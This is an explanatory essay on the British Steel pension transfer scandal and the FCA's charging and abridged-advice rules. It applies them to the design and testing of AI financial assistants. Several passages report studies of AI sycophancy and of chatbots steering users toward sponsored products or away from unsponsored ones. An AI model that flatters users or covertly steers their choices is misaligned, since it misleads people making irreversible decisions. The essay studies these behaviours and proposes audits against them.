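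In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed an interpersonal conflict with either a sycophantic AI model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who got the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% when the conversation was hypothetical and 10% when they chatted live. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, yet participants trusted it more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to use it again.

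An assistant talking to a steelworker who is furious with Tata might leave out that the Pension Protection Fund pays whether or not Tata survives. He might well trust the assistant anyway, much as most of the union's members trusted their advisers.

Sycophantic advice doesn't always push people further in the direction they were already going. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 American adults a range of small decisions from economics experiments, such as how much to invest in a fund or how much money to give a stranger. Each person said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

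The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. The deliberately flattering chatbot brought people together less but did not drive them apart. Of 249 researchers who made predictions in advance, 82% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

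Conlon and Schwardmann think the explanation is that even slanted advice contains useful information. A person who has thought of two reasons to invest may hear three more, but also one good reason not to. People who expect flattery can also discount it. If an assistant praises almost every plan, the user learns little from its praise but a lot from an objection. Frequent AI users converged more than occasional users, which fits this explanation.

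This is the best evidence that sycophancy does not always lead to bad decisions, and it covers 30 kinds of decision, while most studies cover one or two. But the participants had a mild preference about a few dollars, whereas many steelworkers had spent months losing faith in their employer, alongside workmates who felt the same. Talking to the chatbot also made people more confident that they had chosen well, whether or not the question had a right answer. Extra confidence has drawbacks as well as benefits when people face a decision they can't reverse.

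An assistant that brings people's views closer together doesn't necessarily improve pension decisions either, because it changes minds on both sides. About 40,000 British Steel members could have transferred, and about 7,700 did. Suppose an assistant had persuaded one in ten of those who left to stay, and one in twenty of the other 32,300 to leave. There would have been 770 fewer transfers from the first group and about 1,600 more from the second, a net increase of roughly 850. The one-in-ten and one-in-twenty rates are invented, but where most people are already making the right choice, an assistant that gives everyone a few good arguments for the opposite choice can do harm without flattering anybody.

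Whether companies will correct sycophancy depends partly on what users want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening questions to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. That is some comfort, but the earlier experiment found that people preferred a sycophantic model to a non-sycophantic one. Both preferences make sense if today's assistants already flatter people about as much as they like, in which case the market will not make sycophancy much worse or much better.

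A human adviser who asked a client "What makes you special?" risked losing £6,000, whereas an AI company whose assistant asks the same question risks, at worst, annoying a user. It should therefore be easier for the company to have its assistant challenge users, if it wants to.

### One assistant, many savers

Active Wealth advised 153 British Steel members to transfer. If 29% of the 40,000 eligible members had asked the same AI assistant and it had misled 5% of them, it would have misled about 580 people, nearly four times the number Active Wealth advised to transfer.

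The FCA's review raises this concern on a larger scale. Firms that build on the same few models may behave similarly, so that one fault spreads across the market before anyone notices it. But having many human advisers doesn't protect clients either if they all favour the same recommendation, and over 60% of the nearly 2,500 firms in the human market recommended a transfer to at least three-quarters of their clients.

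An AI's errors may also be harder to recognise than this comparison implies. Aon found that the same tool, given the same information, made different recommendations on different occasions. Two members with identical pensions could get opposite answers without knowing it, and the bias might be visible only when many recommendations are examined together.

Regulated advisers need the FCA's permission to work, and their clients can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A general-purpose assistant has no licence and no capital of its own. The company behind it may be far richer than any advice firm, but someone who loses money by following its investment advice has no formal route to compensation, although consumer law might help in some cases. People who use AI for their personal finances are more likely to be mistaken about this. Among them, 41% thought they could complain formally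 or go to the Ombudsman, compared with 21% of all consumers.

Full transfer advice took a human adviser 20 to 25 hours, whereas an AI assistant can return to the subject every evening for a year without tiring. The FCA's review raises the possibility that firms will learn which wording or prompt works on each customer and adjust it during the conversation. Advisers with a talent for selling did this by instinct, but only with one client at a time.

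The same stamina would have helped in 2017, when members could hardly find anyone to ask about a transfer. An assistant could have answered a member without a wait, even at midnight after a shift, and worked out what he would get from each option at the age he hoped to retire, provided it had the right figures and did the sums correctly.

An AI assistant could also have been free for the pension scheme member. Only about 9% of British adults take regulated financial advice in a year, and full transfer advice costs thousands of pounds. Contingent charging also made advice look free, but only by charging the clients who transferred. Advertising and subscriptions pay for free AI, which is better for the member because the income doesn't depend on whether they transfer, although the people on the cheapest plans are the ones who see the adverts.

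Good advice from a chatbot also works. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, many more investors chose the better fund when the bank's chatbot promoted it than without advice.

Another advantage of AI assistants is that a chat produces a transcript of exactly what each side wrote, though this helps only if the company keeps it and someone independent can read it. The FCA had no such record of Active Wealth's face-to-face meetings with steelworkers. It had to reconstruct them from what clients remembered, because the firm's paperwork was false.

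A company can also test an assistant before anyone relies on it. It can invent a member who would clearly be better off staying, ask the assistant about him a thousand times, and then repeat the test with the member saying he has decided to leave. Any difference in the recommendations measures how far the assistant gives way. Testing Indian insurance agents required researchers to train people and send them out one visit at a time, and no regulator could have done this with every adviser in Britain. Once a company finds a fault, it can correct it for all users at once, though too late for members who have already transferred.

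### Whether dishonest advisers spoil the comparison

A reasonable objection is that the pension scandal is the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. Darren Reynolds took hidden commissions, falsified clients' forms and lied to them about exit fees. An AI assistant has no bank account and no personal use for money. Comparing it with people like Reynolds suggests that the problem is bad character and the remedy is to find and ban the culprits, which makes little sense for software. The comparison may also be unfair to AI companies, none of which has done anything similar to pension savers.

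This objection would be strong if dishonesty explained most of the harm, but Active Wealth accounted for only about 2% of the British Steel transfers. If the FCA is right that about 3,500 members received unsuitable advice, Active Wealth could have given only around 4% of that advice, even if all its recommendations were unsuitable. There may have been other dishonest firms, but when firms had to review their own British Steel advice, they judged 49% of it unsuitable. It would be surprising if dishonest advisers had given half the advice in the market and then reviewed it honestly. Poor judgement and a habit of giving clients what they asked for explain the unsuitable advice better.

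Greubel and colleagues also argue that distorted financial advice need not be deliberate exploitation, citing Canadian advisers who bought for themselves the costly funds they recommended. An AI assistant can give distorted advice without anyone lying, so firms where this happened are a much better comparison for it than Active Wealth.

Nobody has measured how much of the unsuitable British Steel advice was sincere. Even an adviser who believes in a transfer differs from a language model, whose answer may change when the user rephrases the question. A sincere adviser can also feel ashamed of bad advice and be more careful with the next client. An assistant improves only if the company that runs it finds out what went wrong, which could take a long time, because a pension scheme member who transferred on bad advice may not discover it for twenty years.

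## The ban on fees that depend on a transfer

Since 1 October 2020 a British adviser has had to charge a client the same amount whether the advice is to transfer a defined benefit pension or to keep it. The FCA did not introduce such a rule in 2018 because it lacked evidence. By July 2019 it was calling contingent charging "an obvious conflict of interest", as Godfrey reported in *FCA weighs up U-turn to ban contingent charging on DB transfers*.

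The FCA still could not prove that the fees caused bad advice, so it relied on comparing the harm each possible mistake would do. A client who cannot afford advice normally stays in the scheme and keeps a guaranteed income for life, while a client who transfers on bad advice cannot go back. The FCA estimated that two in three of the people who would stop taking advice because of the ban should not have transferred anyway. The rest might have gained from leaving, but staying would do them no material harm.

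### What the rule covers

The ban was meant to change the outcome in the earlier example of two honest advisers. On contingent fees, the adviser who thought most clients should stay brought in a quarter as much as the one who thought most should transfer. If both instead charge all of their hundred clients £3,000, each brings in £300,000, and the cautious adviser can stay in business.

Firms could try to bring back contingent fees in another form, so the rule covers more than the headline fee. The FCA's *COBS 19.1B Ban on contingent charging for pension transfers and conversions* (2020), the part of its handbook that contains the ban, applies to advice on the transfer, arranging it, advice on where to invest the money and any continued advice afterwards. A firm should not quote everyone the same fee and then not try to collect it from clients who stay in their scheme. Nor should it do part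 of the analysis, decline to advise further and waive the bill, or give clients a discount on another service for staying. To rule out token fees, a firm must charge at least as much for transfer advice as it would for investment advice on the same sum. The ban also covers connected firms and later changes to a fee that make it depend on the outcome.

The FCA also refused to let firms charge separately for arranging a transfer, because a firm could then cut its advice fee and make up the difference through the arrangement fee.

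Some respondents suggested letting firms keep contingent fees if they could show that individual advisers' pay did not depend on the outcome. The FCA had seen no evidence that firms could show this, and thought such an arrangement would be complex to supervise. It also rejected a price cap, which would have reduced the conflict without removing it.

The FCA is loosening some of its other advice rules. From June 2027, firms will find it easier to give narrow advice on a single decision, according to Wraight (2026) in *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*. In its March 2026 consultation on these changes, the FCA proposed to keep its general charging requirements, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The investment platform Transact noted that the FCA did not intend simplified advice for cases involving defined benefit transfers.

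### Who can still pay only if they transfer

The ban has an exception for people who can't pay for advice from money reasonably available to them, and who are also seriously ill or in serious financial difficulty. Serious illness means a medical condition that usually brings life expectancy below 75. Smoking or drinking alone is not enough. A client is likely to count as being in financial difficulty if bills are a heavy burden and they have missed payments in at least three of the past six months. They must also be able to access the pension money straight after the transfer. Firms cannot charge clients who qualify for the exception more than they would have paid without it.

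Some respondents pointed out that the exceptions to the ban left vulnerable people facing the conflict that the FCA was removing for everyone else. Debt charities were among those who doubted that a transfer usually suits someone in debt, since a gambler or persistent overspender might lose the pension too. The FCA changed its forecast to assume that one in five people covered by the exceptions should keep their pensions.

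The regulator expected about 11% of clients to qualify for an exception to the ban. Bridger and colleagues found that around 5% did in the first six months and close to 1% after that. They saw no significant sign that firms were using the exceptions to get round the ban.

### The workplace pension as a cheap default

A flat fee for the initial advice does not reduce the yearly charge that follows, so the FCA turned to the client's workplace pension. Many people with an old defined benefit pension also pay into a defined contribution scheme through their current job. That scheme puts their money in a default fund unless they choose another. The default fund is meant to suit all members without continued advice, and typically costs less than the products advisers had been recommending.

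An adviser who recommends a transfer must now show that the proposed product is more suitable than the default fund of an available workplace scheme. Under the old rule, the adviser only had to explain why it was at least as suitable. If the two are equally suitable, the adviser can no longer justify recommending the other product over the workplace scheme.

Some respondents predicted that firms would simply add a paragraph to each report dismissing the workplace scheme. The FCA replied that such standard paragraphs were unlikely to comply with its rules. Others said that some clients wanted continued advice and could not pay for it through a workplace scheme. The FCA answered that many people's circumstances change little from year to year, so they would gain nothing from continued advice.

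More clients moved into workplace schemes after the rules changed, but still far fewer than signed up for ongoing advice. Bridger and colleagues found that the share of transferring clients who agreed to ongoing advice fell from about 75% to between 60% and 66%.

This leaves a large incentive in place. In the earlier example of a £300,000 transfer, the ongoing charges came to £14,700 over 20 years. If 75% of transferring clients agree to pay them, each transfer brings in an average of about £11,000 in future charges. At 63%, the average is about £9,300. Before the ban, the firm also earned a £6,000 contingent fee. On these assumptions, the average reward for recommending a transfer fell from around £17,000 to £9,300, so more than half of the incentive remained after the reforms.

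### Comparing firms that had charged in different ways

The January 2025 evaluation by Bridger and colleagues covers the two years before the rules took effect and the two years after. It excludes 2023 because upheaval in the gilt market affected transfers so much that year.

Many things changed in 2020, so the researchers could not isolate the ban's effect by comparing the number of firms before and after it. Instead, they compared firms that had charged at least one client a contingent fee in the previous two years with firms that had charged no contingent fees. The ban should have made little difference to the second group, so its record gives an idea of what would have happened to the first group without the ban. Suppose each group starts with 100 firms, and 40 in the first group and 15 in the second stop giving transfer advice. The researchers would attribute the 25 extra departures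 to the ban.

On this basis, the ban reduced the number of firms by about 129 in the year after the FCA announced the final rules, and by 195 up to September 2022. Only 446 firms gave any client transfer advice in the last six months of that period. If the estimate of 195 is right, the ban removed about three in ten of the firms that would otherwise have been active.

Two further models estimated the ban's effect on the chance that a particular firm would give transfer advice. One estimated a reduction of about 6 percentage points, and the other a reduction of 2.8 points that was not statistically significant. Bridger and colleagues describe their results overall as inconclusive.

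The method also depends on other events affecting the two groups equally. But the contingent firms earned a larger share of their income from transfers, 12.4% on average against 7.5%, and typically spent a larger share of their income on insurance. Rising premiums or falling demand might therefore have driven more of them out even without the ban. Premiums rose similarly for both groups, which makes this less worrying.

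The estimates also don't show whether the firms that left were the high-risk ones. The number of firms that the FCA's supervisors would class as high-risk was rising until the announcement and then fell, which is encouraging. But supervision may explain more of this fall than the ban does. About 70% of the high-risk firms the FCA identified in its 2018 reviews had stopped giving transfer advice by the end of that year, long before the new rules.

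### Fees did not fall

The FCA had expected the price of full advice to fall by £2,500 to £3,500 for people who transferred. Instead, the average price for clients advised to transfer rose from about £6,900 just before the ban to a peak of £7,300 in March 2022, and was £7,100 that September. It fell after allowing for inflation. Clients advised to stay paid more than before, and their average reached about £4,000 in late 2021. The FCA intended this, since many of them had previously paid nothing.

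The two averages still differed by £3,000, even though firms had to charge the same for either recommendation. Differences in pension size explain much of the gap. A firm can charge everyone 2%, which comes to £7,000 on a transfer value of £350,000 and £4,000 on one of £200,000. The rules allow this as long as each client would pay the same after either recommendation.

### Why so few people now take transfer advice

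Bridger and colleagues also give figures for the whole market. The average pension in the table is their figure for the total value of pensions advised on, divided by the number of people advised.

| Year to March | People advised | Transfers | Average pension | Transfer specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 58,956 | 32,452 | £366,000 | 3,614 |
| 2021 | 40,701 | 25,126 | £428,000 | 3,596 |
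| 2022 | 36,216 | 22,434 | £429,000 | 2,926 |
| 2023 | 23,549 | 13,765 | £319,000 | 2,357 |
| 2024 | 9,239 | 3,981 | £194,000 | 1,646 |

The number of people advised fell by 84% in four years, but the ban was not the only cause. Transfer values peaked at the end of November 2021, so members were getting very attractive offers for most of the first two years. Demand should have been strong, yet the number of people advised fell by 39% in those two years. Rising gilt yields can't explain much of this early drop, which makes the ban a plausible cause, along with the pandemic, closer supervision and the cost of insurance.

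Insurance was a serious problem for small firms. The median premium among firms in this market rose from £20,437 in the six months to March 2019 to £35,000 in the six months to September 2020, just before the ban began. The FCA's 2018 findings on unsuitable advice had alarmed insurers, and the Financial Ombudsman Service had gained the power to make larger awards. By September 2022 the median premium was £50,438.

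The number of people advised then fell by another 74% between the years to March 2022 and March 2024. Bridger and colleagues think rising gilt yields probably caused this fall. A member whose transfer value has halved has much less reason to ask about leaving. Just over half of the total fall came in this period, and that part would probably have happened without the ban.

### Whether the advice improved

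The ban was mainly meant to make advice more suitable, but the evaluation did not measure suitability. File reviews by FCA supervisors suggest that unsuitable advice has become less common, though the samples are small and the supervisors deliberately pick firms that worry them.

The proportion of clients who went on to transfer doesn't settle the question either. In the table, it rose from 55% in the year to March 2020 to 62% in each of the next two years. Firms may have become better at identifying people who shouldn't transfer and turning them away before giving full advice, in which case a higher proportion would be a good sign. Or firms may have been as keen on transfers as ever, because they could still collect the yearly charge afterwards.

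This gap matters for the FCA's estimate of the ban's benefits. Before introducing the ban, the FCA considered four scenarios. In the two where the ban prevented most unsuitable advice, clients gained between £209 million and £1,040 million a year from better decisions. In the two where it was much less effective, they lost £62 million a year, because people who missed out on good transfers lost more than others gained by avoiding bad ones. Those two scenarios showed an overall benefit only because clients would spend at least £421 million a year less on advice.

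Revenue from full transfer advice fell by only £62 million in the first year, from £236 million to £174 million, and it had begun to fall before the rules took effect. Bridger and colleagues conclude that the reforms were worthwhile even without the cheaper advice. That is reasonable if the ban prevented many unsuitable transfers, but nobody knows whether it did.

### Payments that a fee rule does not stop

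The FCA had tried to control advisers' pay before. It banned commission on retail investment products from 31 December 2012, though only for new business, as Transact explains. Active Wealth still took commission by routing it through two other companies, so an inspector who checked only its client charges would have found nothing alarming.

The 2020 rule is wider than a ban on commission because it covers connected firms and any arrangement that could give them a reason to favour a transfer. Active Wealth's conduct would have broken this rule too, but Darren Reynolds was already breaking the existing rules and hiding it. Uncovering this required tracing payments through company bank accounts.

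A rule about how qualified advisers charge also cannot prevent advice from people who are not allowed to give it. In September 2026, for example, the FCA (2026) decided to ban Daniel Thomas from financial services and fine him £742,700 for recklessly giving transfer advice that he was neither qualified nor allowed to give.

### A payment-neutral AI assistant

The pension record suggests that when people consult an AI assistant about an irreversible choice, its owner's income should not depend on what they choose. This is an inference, because the ban's effect on the quality of advice is unknown and the chatbot experiments varied what a model was told to promote, not how its owner earned money.

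The main requirement would be that neither the model's developer nor the assistant's operator earns more from one choice by the user than from the other. A subscription meets this requirement, as does a flat fee from a pension scheme for each member who uses the assistant. A referral fee from a pension provider breaks it, and so does a pay-per-click advert that only people thinking of leaving have a reason to click on. The requirement should also cover connected companies and discounts on other products, as the British rule does.

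It should also cover money the company receives later, which the British rule handled badly. Suppose the pension provider in the earlier example, which charges 0.4% a year, runs a free assistant. If growth just matches inflation, a user who transfers £300,000 and spends it evenly over 20 years will pay the company about £12,000 in all, while a user who doesn't transfer will pay nothing. The company therefore has a financial interest in the transfer even though the conversation is free.

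It could instead pass the question to an assistant run by an organisation with no stake in the answer. The FCA considered making a second firm check every piece of transfer advice, but decided against it partly because clients would have to pay more. A second assistant would cost far less, though it might repeat the first one's mistakes if it used the same underlying model.

Companies may prefer to promise that their sales teams have no influence over the model. This resembles the proposal to let firms keep contingent fees as long as the individual adviser's pay was unaffected, and outsiders would struggle to check either one. Commercial aims can enter through the assistant's instructions or its training. If a company trained a model partly on which conversations led users to open an account, it would reward the same kind of recommendations that contingent fees did. It is easier to check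 contracts and accounts for payments linked to a choice, though Active Wealth showed that this check can fail.

A further safeguard, modelled on the workplace pension rule, would be to make the assistant compare any recommendation with a cheap default. The British rule requires a comparison only of the places where the money might go after a transfer, so the assistant should first compare transferring with keeping the pension. If the user has good reasons to leave, the assistant would then have to show why anything more expensive was better than the workplace scheme. In the flight-booking tests, models almost stopped recommending the expensive sponsored flight when the customer asked for a comparison table, which is some evidence that this safeguard would help.

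The FCA's worry about standard paragraphs applies more strongly to AI assistants, because a language model can write a plausible reason to reject the workplace scheme, tailored to the user, in seconds, while a human adviser has to put some effort into inventing one. The comparison should therefore include figures that the user can check. If the default fund costs 0.4% a year and the recommended one 1.5%, the assistant should state that the first-year charges on £300,000 would be £1,200 and £4,500.

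None of this would stop an assistant from agreeing too readily with a user who has already decided to leave, since training can cause this regardless of how the company makes money.

The first stage of testing the design could be an audit of revenue. An auditor would invent two users who differ only in what they choose, add up everything the company and its partners would earn from each over 20 years, and check that the totals match.

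Next, researchers could put the same invented pension cases to two versions of an assistant, one run on neutral terms and one run by a company that gains from transfers. With 1,000 conversations on each, they could barely distinguish a transfer rate of 13% from 10%. Including cases where a transfer is clearly right, such as when the client is terminally ill, would show whether the neutral assistant had simply become reluctant to recommend transfers.

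The hardest stage would be testing real use. Companies that now earn referral fees could switch to flat payment at different times, and researchers could compare them with companies that had not yet switched, much as Bridger and colleagues compared advice firms. Pension specialists would rate samples of conversations from before and after each switch, without knowing how the company was paid. Their ratings would measure whether the advice was suitable, which the British evaluation did not. If the ratings did not improve after the switch, the more likely causes of bad advice would be the model's training or what users wanted to hear.

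## Abridged advice, which can say no but never yes

Under the ban on contingent fees, savers who should obviously keep their pensions could have to pay thousands of pounds for advice to do so. The FCA therefore let firms offer abridged advice from the day the ban began. This shorter, cheaper form of advice can recommend keeping the pension but never transferring it.

### From triage to full advice

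Many firms begin with triage, a general explanation of how defined benefit and defined contribution pensions differ. The FCA's *Advising on pension transfers*, its guidance for firms, treats triage as education and suggests giving every customer the same material. Advice about a transfer usually has only two outcomes, stay or transfer, so a remark like "you should get advice" can easily sound like a recommendation to transfer. The guidance gives the example of an adviser who listens to someone's circumstances for an hour and then says, "I think we can make this work for you".

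For the same reason, the FCA told firms not to use decision trees or traffic-light questionnaires in triage, since a saver who scores green will probably take that as advice to transfer. Some firms objected that this stopped them from filtering out people who clearly should not transfer.

Abridged advice lets them do that filtering. The adviser carries out a full fact-find, covering the client's income, spending, family, other assets and retirement plans, and assesses the client's attitude to risk, including the risk of giving up a guaranteed income. The adviser also considers what the existing scheme would pay. The FCA's rules for this service, *COBS 19.1A Abridged advice on pension transfers and pension conversions*, then require the adviser either to recommend staying or to say that they cannot take a view without giving full advice. An adviser who thinks a transfer may well be in the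 client's interests must still say that they cannot take a view.

The rule is one-sided because the adviser has done only part of the analysis. In abridged advice, they are not allowed to project what the transfer value could grow to, work out the cost of replacing the pension, or consider where the money would go. They can still find that the client depends on the guaranteed income and could not cope with losing it, which is enough to recommend staying. To recommend leaving, they would have to compare the scheme with a particular alternative, including its investments and charges.

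One of the guidance's examples is a client two years from retirement whose defined benefit and state pensions will pay for the life the couple want. The client once received some free shares and sold them immediately, and dislikes the idea of a variable income. The adviser can recommend staying in the scheme without requesting its full details.

A client who is told the answer is "unclear" can go on to full advice, but the firm must first check that they understand what it costs. The firm deducts the abridged fee so that the client does not pay twice for the same work. In one price list in the FCA's guidance, abridged advice costs £900 and full advice costs £1,250 plus 0.5% of the transfer value. Full advice on a £300,000 transfer would therefore cost £2,750, so a client who continued would pay another £1,850. Abridged advice does not satisfy the legal duty to take advice, so even an insistent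 client cannot use it alone to give up benefits worth more than £30,000.

### Why advisers start by assuming "no"

In both abridged and full advice, the adviser must start by assuming that a transfer will not suit the client. Regulators introduced this presumption after the widespread mis-selling of pension transfers in the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to the FCA's June 2017 consultation paper, *Advising on Pension Transfers*. The paper proposed dropping it because the pension freedoms had made transfers suitable for some people who previously had no good reason to leave their schemes. The FCA wanted advisers to judge each case from a neutral position while keeping in mind that most people would be better off staying.

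The Pensions and Lifetime Savings Association (PLSA), which represents workplace pension schemes, agreed. Its *Advising on Pension Transfers* (2017) argued that the change was quite limited, because it replaced a belief about each individual with a belief about most people, and the vast majority would still get the same advice. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA on consumers' interests, noted in its response, *Advising on Pension transfers Consultation* (2017), that a transfer can be a "one way decision" and wanted advisers to have to prove that the transfer was in the client's interest.

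In February 2018 the UK Parliament committee that investigated the British Steel case said the proposal to drop the presumption of unsuitability "looks reckless", and in March the FCA abandoned it. The FCA's policy statement, *Advising on Pension Transfers*, cited the high proportion of unsuitable advice and the unsettled question of how clients should pay for advice. According to Money Age's *U-turn as FCA decides to keep DB transfer ‘unsuitable’ starting point*, responses to the consultation had favoured a more neutral start, but the FCA thought the presumption might help offset the incentive created by contingent fees.

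The FCA later banned most of those fees but kept the presumption. Its *COBS 19.1 Pension transfers, conversions, and opt-outs*, last updated in June 2026, still tells advisers to start from that presumption. They should consider a transfer suitable only if they can clearly demonstrate, on contemporary evidence, that it is in the client's best interests.

### How sure an adviser should be

Suppose a wrong transfer costs the client an amount *L*, a right one gains them *G*, and staying changes nothing. If the chance that a transfer is right is *p*, the client can expect to gain *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average by transferring. This is positive only when

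*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*).

If a wrong transfer loses £60,000 and a right one gains £20,000, the adviser should recommend a transfer only when the chance that it is right exceeds 60,000 ÷ 80,000, or 75%. An adviser who thinks a transfer has a 60% chance of working out should recommend staying, even though the transfer is more likely than not to succeed. If the loss and the gain were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

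The FCA's *Key findings on our recent work on pension transfer advice* reports on 154 transfers at 18 firms. The FCA judged 74 suitable and 45 unsuitable, and could not classify the rest. Of the 119 it classified, 62% were suitable, well short of 75%. With the invented stakes above, the 74 suitable transfers would gain £1.48 million in total and the 45 unsuitable ones would lose £2.7 million. Each suitable transfer would have to gain about £36,500 for the gains to match the losses.

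This is only a rough illustration, because a suitable transfer does not always make money and the FCA tends to review firms it is worried about. But its other reviews gave similar results. It found 47% of advice suitable in an earlier review and 51% in its first check of British Steel advice, according to *Advising on pension transfers*, an assessment by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the costs and benefits of new rules.

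The starting point changes how much evidence the adviser needs. Suppose only 30% of the people who ask about a transfer should make one, which is odds of 3 to 7. To reach 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, the facts about a particular client must multiply those odds by seven. An adviser who starts at 50% thinks that multiplying by three is enough. But that raises the true odds only to 9 to 7, so this adviser will recommend a transfer when the chance that it is right is 56%, while sincerely believing it is 75%.

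The PLSA's argument holds for advisers who remember that most people should stay, since they would start from about 30% even without a formal presumption. Advisers who earned a fee only from transfers had an incentive to overlook this.

The formula also leaves out the value of choosing later. Suppose the chance that a transfer is right is 80%, just above the threshold. Transferring now is worth 0.8 × £20,000 − 0.2 × £60,000 = £4,000 on average. Now suppose the client will know for certain in a year, perhaps because of a medical diagnosis, and waiting reduces the gain from a right transfer by £2,000. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × £18,000 = £14,400 on average, because the client can stay if a transfer turns out to be wrong.

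If waiting costs *c*, transferring now is better only when *p* exceeds *L* ÷ (*L* + *c*), which is about 97% here. This threshold is an extreme case, because a year rarely resolves all the uncertainty. If the client learns nothing, waiting only costs money. A transfer value can also fall, and a fall that wiped out the whole £20,000 gain would return the threshold to 75%.

The FCA's guidance lets firms suggest that clients who do not need the money yet wait until nearer retirement before seeking advice. But the FCA notes that members who wait until the last year before the scheme's normal retirement date may need their trustees' permission to transfer.

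### A thousand savers at the gate

Abridged advice screens savers before full advice. Suppose 1,000 savers ask about a transfer, and 700 of them should stay. If abridged advice identifies 60% of those 700, it tells 420 people to stay and sends the other 580 on to full advice as "unclear". Those 580 consist of 280 people who should stay and 300 who should transfer.

So only 52% of the people who hear "unclear" should transfer, well below the 75% threshold. "Unclear" would be a good enough reason to transfer by itself only if the gate stopped at least 600 of the 700, or 86%.

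The gate still prevents a lot of harm. Suppose full advice approves everyone who should transfer and half of those who should not. Without the gate, 350 people who should have stayed transfer, compared with 140 with it. If each of those transfers costs £60,000, the gate saves £12.6 million. It also reduces the total cost of advice. If full advice costs £3,000, advising all 1,000 people costs £3 million. If everyone pays £500 for abridged advice and 580 people pay another £2,500 to continue, the total is £1.95 million.

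These figures probably overstate the benefit of abridged advice. The 280 people who should stay but get past it are the harder cases, whose circumstances look most like a good reason to transfer, so full advice may wrongly approve more than half of them. Abridged advice will also stop some people who should transfer. If it stopped 15 of the 300, they would lose £300,000 in total, although they could return with better information.

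### How firms used abridged advice

Bridger and colleagues found that 56% of active firms gave abridged advice in the first six months after the reforms, and 63% did in the six months to September 2022. The share rose even though the number of firms giving abridged advice fell from 353 to 280, because the number giving only full advice fell faster, from 279 to 166.

Abridged advice made it affordable to be told not to transfer. Clients who got that answer paid between £600 and £900 on average, far less than the £4,000 that full advice could cost for the same answer. The median firm charged £500, and the most common fee was zero.

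Most clients, however, were told it was unclear whether they should transfer, and the firms' returns to the regulator do not show how many went on to full advice or what it recommended. Depending on who came for advice, the figures could be the same whether abridged advice stopped most of the people who should stay in their schemes or let nearly everybody go on to full advice.

One piece of evidence suggests that abridged advice screened out some clients before they reached full advice. Advisers told a larger share of full-advice clients to transfer after the reforms, but when Bridger and colleagues included people whose abridged advice was to stay, the share held steady at first and then declined. Transfer values were falling by late 2022, which may explain some of the decline.

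Some respondents to the FCA's consultation predicted that abridged advice would bring back contingent charging, because a firm could charge nothing for a "no" and give full advice only to people it intended to advise to transfer. The FCA replied that firms giving full advice should still advise some of the "unclear" clients to stay.

But the firm still has an incentive to send clients on to full advice. If abridged advice is free and full advice costs £3,000, the firm earns nothing by telling a client to stay and may earn £3,000 by saying "unclear". Under the ban, the fee for full advice is the same whatever the firm recommends, but the firm collects it only if the client goes on to full advice. The FCA allows free abridged advice, but a firm that says "unclear" must be able to show that it has complied with the rules on conflicts of interest and contingent charging.

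The FCA's guidance also treats it as a warning sign when a firm tells every client who stops after abridged advice to stay in their scheme and every client who goes on to full advice to transfer. Detecting this pattern requires following clients from one stage to the next, which the market-wide data do not allow.

### An assistant with the same limit

An AI assistant could work under a similar rule. If a user asked whether to give up a defined benefit pension, the assistant could recommend keeping the pension or refer the user to a specialist, but it could not recommend the transfer. More generally, the assistant could recommend an option on its own authority only if the user could undo it later.

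Such an assistant would still discuss the subject. Before answering, it would ask about health, other income, dependants and plans, as an adviser does in a fact-find. It could work out what the scheme would pay at different ages, suggest other ways to reach the user's aim, and argue firmly for staying in the scheme. If it could not find a good reason to stay, it would list the questions for a specialist to settle. A British advice firm that used it to give abridged advice would still need a pension transfer specialist to check the result.

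The evidence for this design is indirect, because the British data do not show whether abridged advice led to better decisions. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, most investors followed the chatbot's recommendation, so a clear "keep your pension" would probably persuade many people. The design also limits the harm from an assistant that is mistaken, sycophantic or working for a company that profits from transfers, because the assistant cannot directly recommend the choice that would do permanent damage.

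It can still influence that choice. A user may, with some reason, take "unclear" as encouragement. In the example above, 30% of all savers should transfer, but 52% of those who hear "unclear" should. The FCA tells firms not to imply that full advice is likely to recommend a transfer, but careful wording cannot stop "unclear" from being evidence for a transfer as long as the assistant says "stay" whenever it can.

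A better answer would tell the user what "unclear" means, for example that about half of the people who get it should keep their pension, if testing supports that figure. The assistant should also explain that it never recommends a transfer. That would be more candid than the British wording, under which an adviser who thinks a transfer may be right must say that they cannot take a view.

An assistant that is not allowed to recommend a transfer can still make one sound attractive, much as the chatbots in the bookshop experiment made the unsponsored books sound dull. The FCA's examples of poor triage would make a useful checklist for testing this. They include exaggerating the risk that a scheme will end up in the Pension Protection Fund, dwelling on flexibility and death benefits, and failing to mention the charges on a defined contribution pot. They also include sending a client only the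 reasons against a transfer, so a tester should look for bias in both directions.

Users may also rephrase the question until they get the answer they want. Suppose an assistant has a 60% chance of identifying someone who should stay each time they ask, and each attempt is independent. After three attempts, 78% of these people will have heard "unclear" at least once, so 549 of the 700 would get through the gate, compared with 280 after one attempt. Real attempts are not independent, but the result may be worse, because a user can learn which facts lead to "stay" and leave them out, as a steelworker might stop mentioning that he has no other savings.

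The assistant could keep the user's first answers and ask what has changed, although this won't help if the user opens an account with another company. But a user who rephrases their answers can get only a referral to a specialist, who must do a full fact-find anyway. With the user's permission, the specialist could also read the earlier conversations and ask why the answers had changed.

Steps before the final decision can be irreversible too. In one of the FCA's examples of poor practice, someone still building up a defined benefit pension asks a firm about transferring. The firm says it cannot advise active members, and doesn't mention that its advice might be to stay. The member leaves the scheme to qualify for the advice and loses the pension they would have earned from then on. The firm never recommended a transfer, so an assistant that avoided only that recommendation could cause the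 same loss. The limit therefore has to cover every step the user cannot undo.

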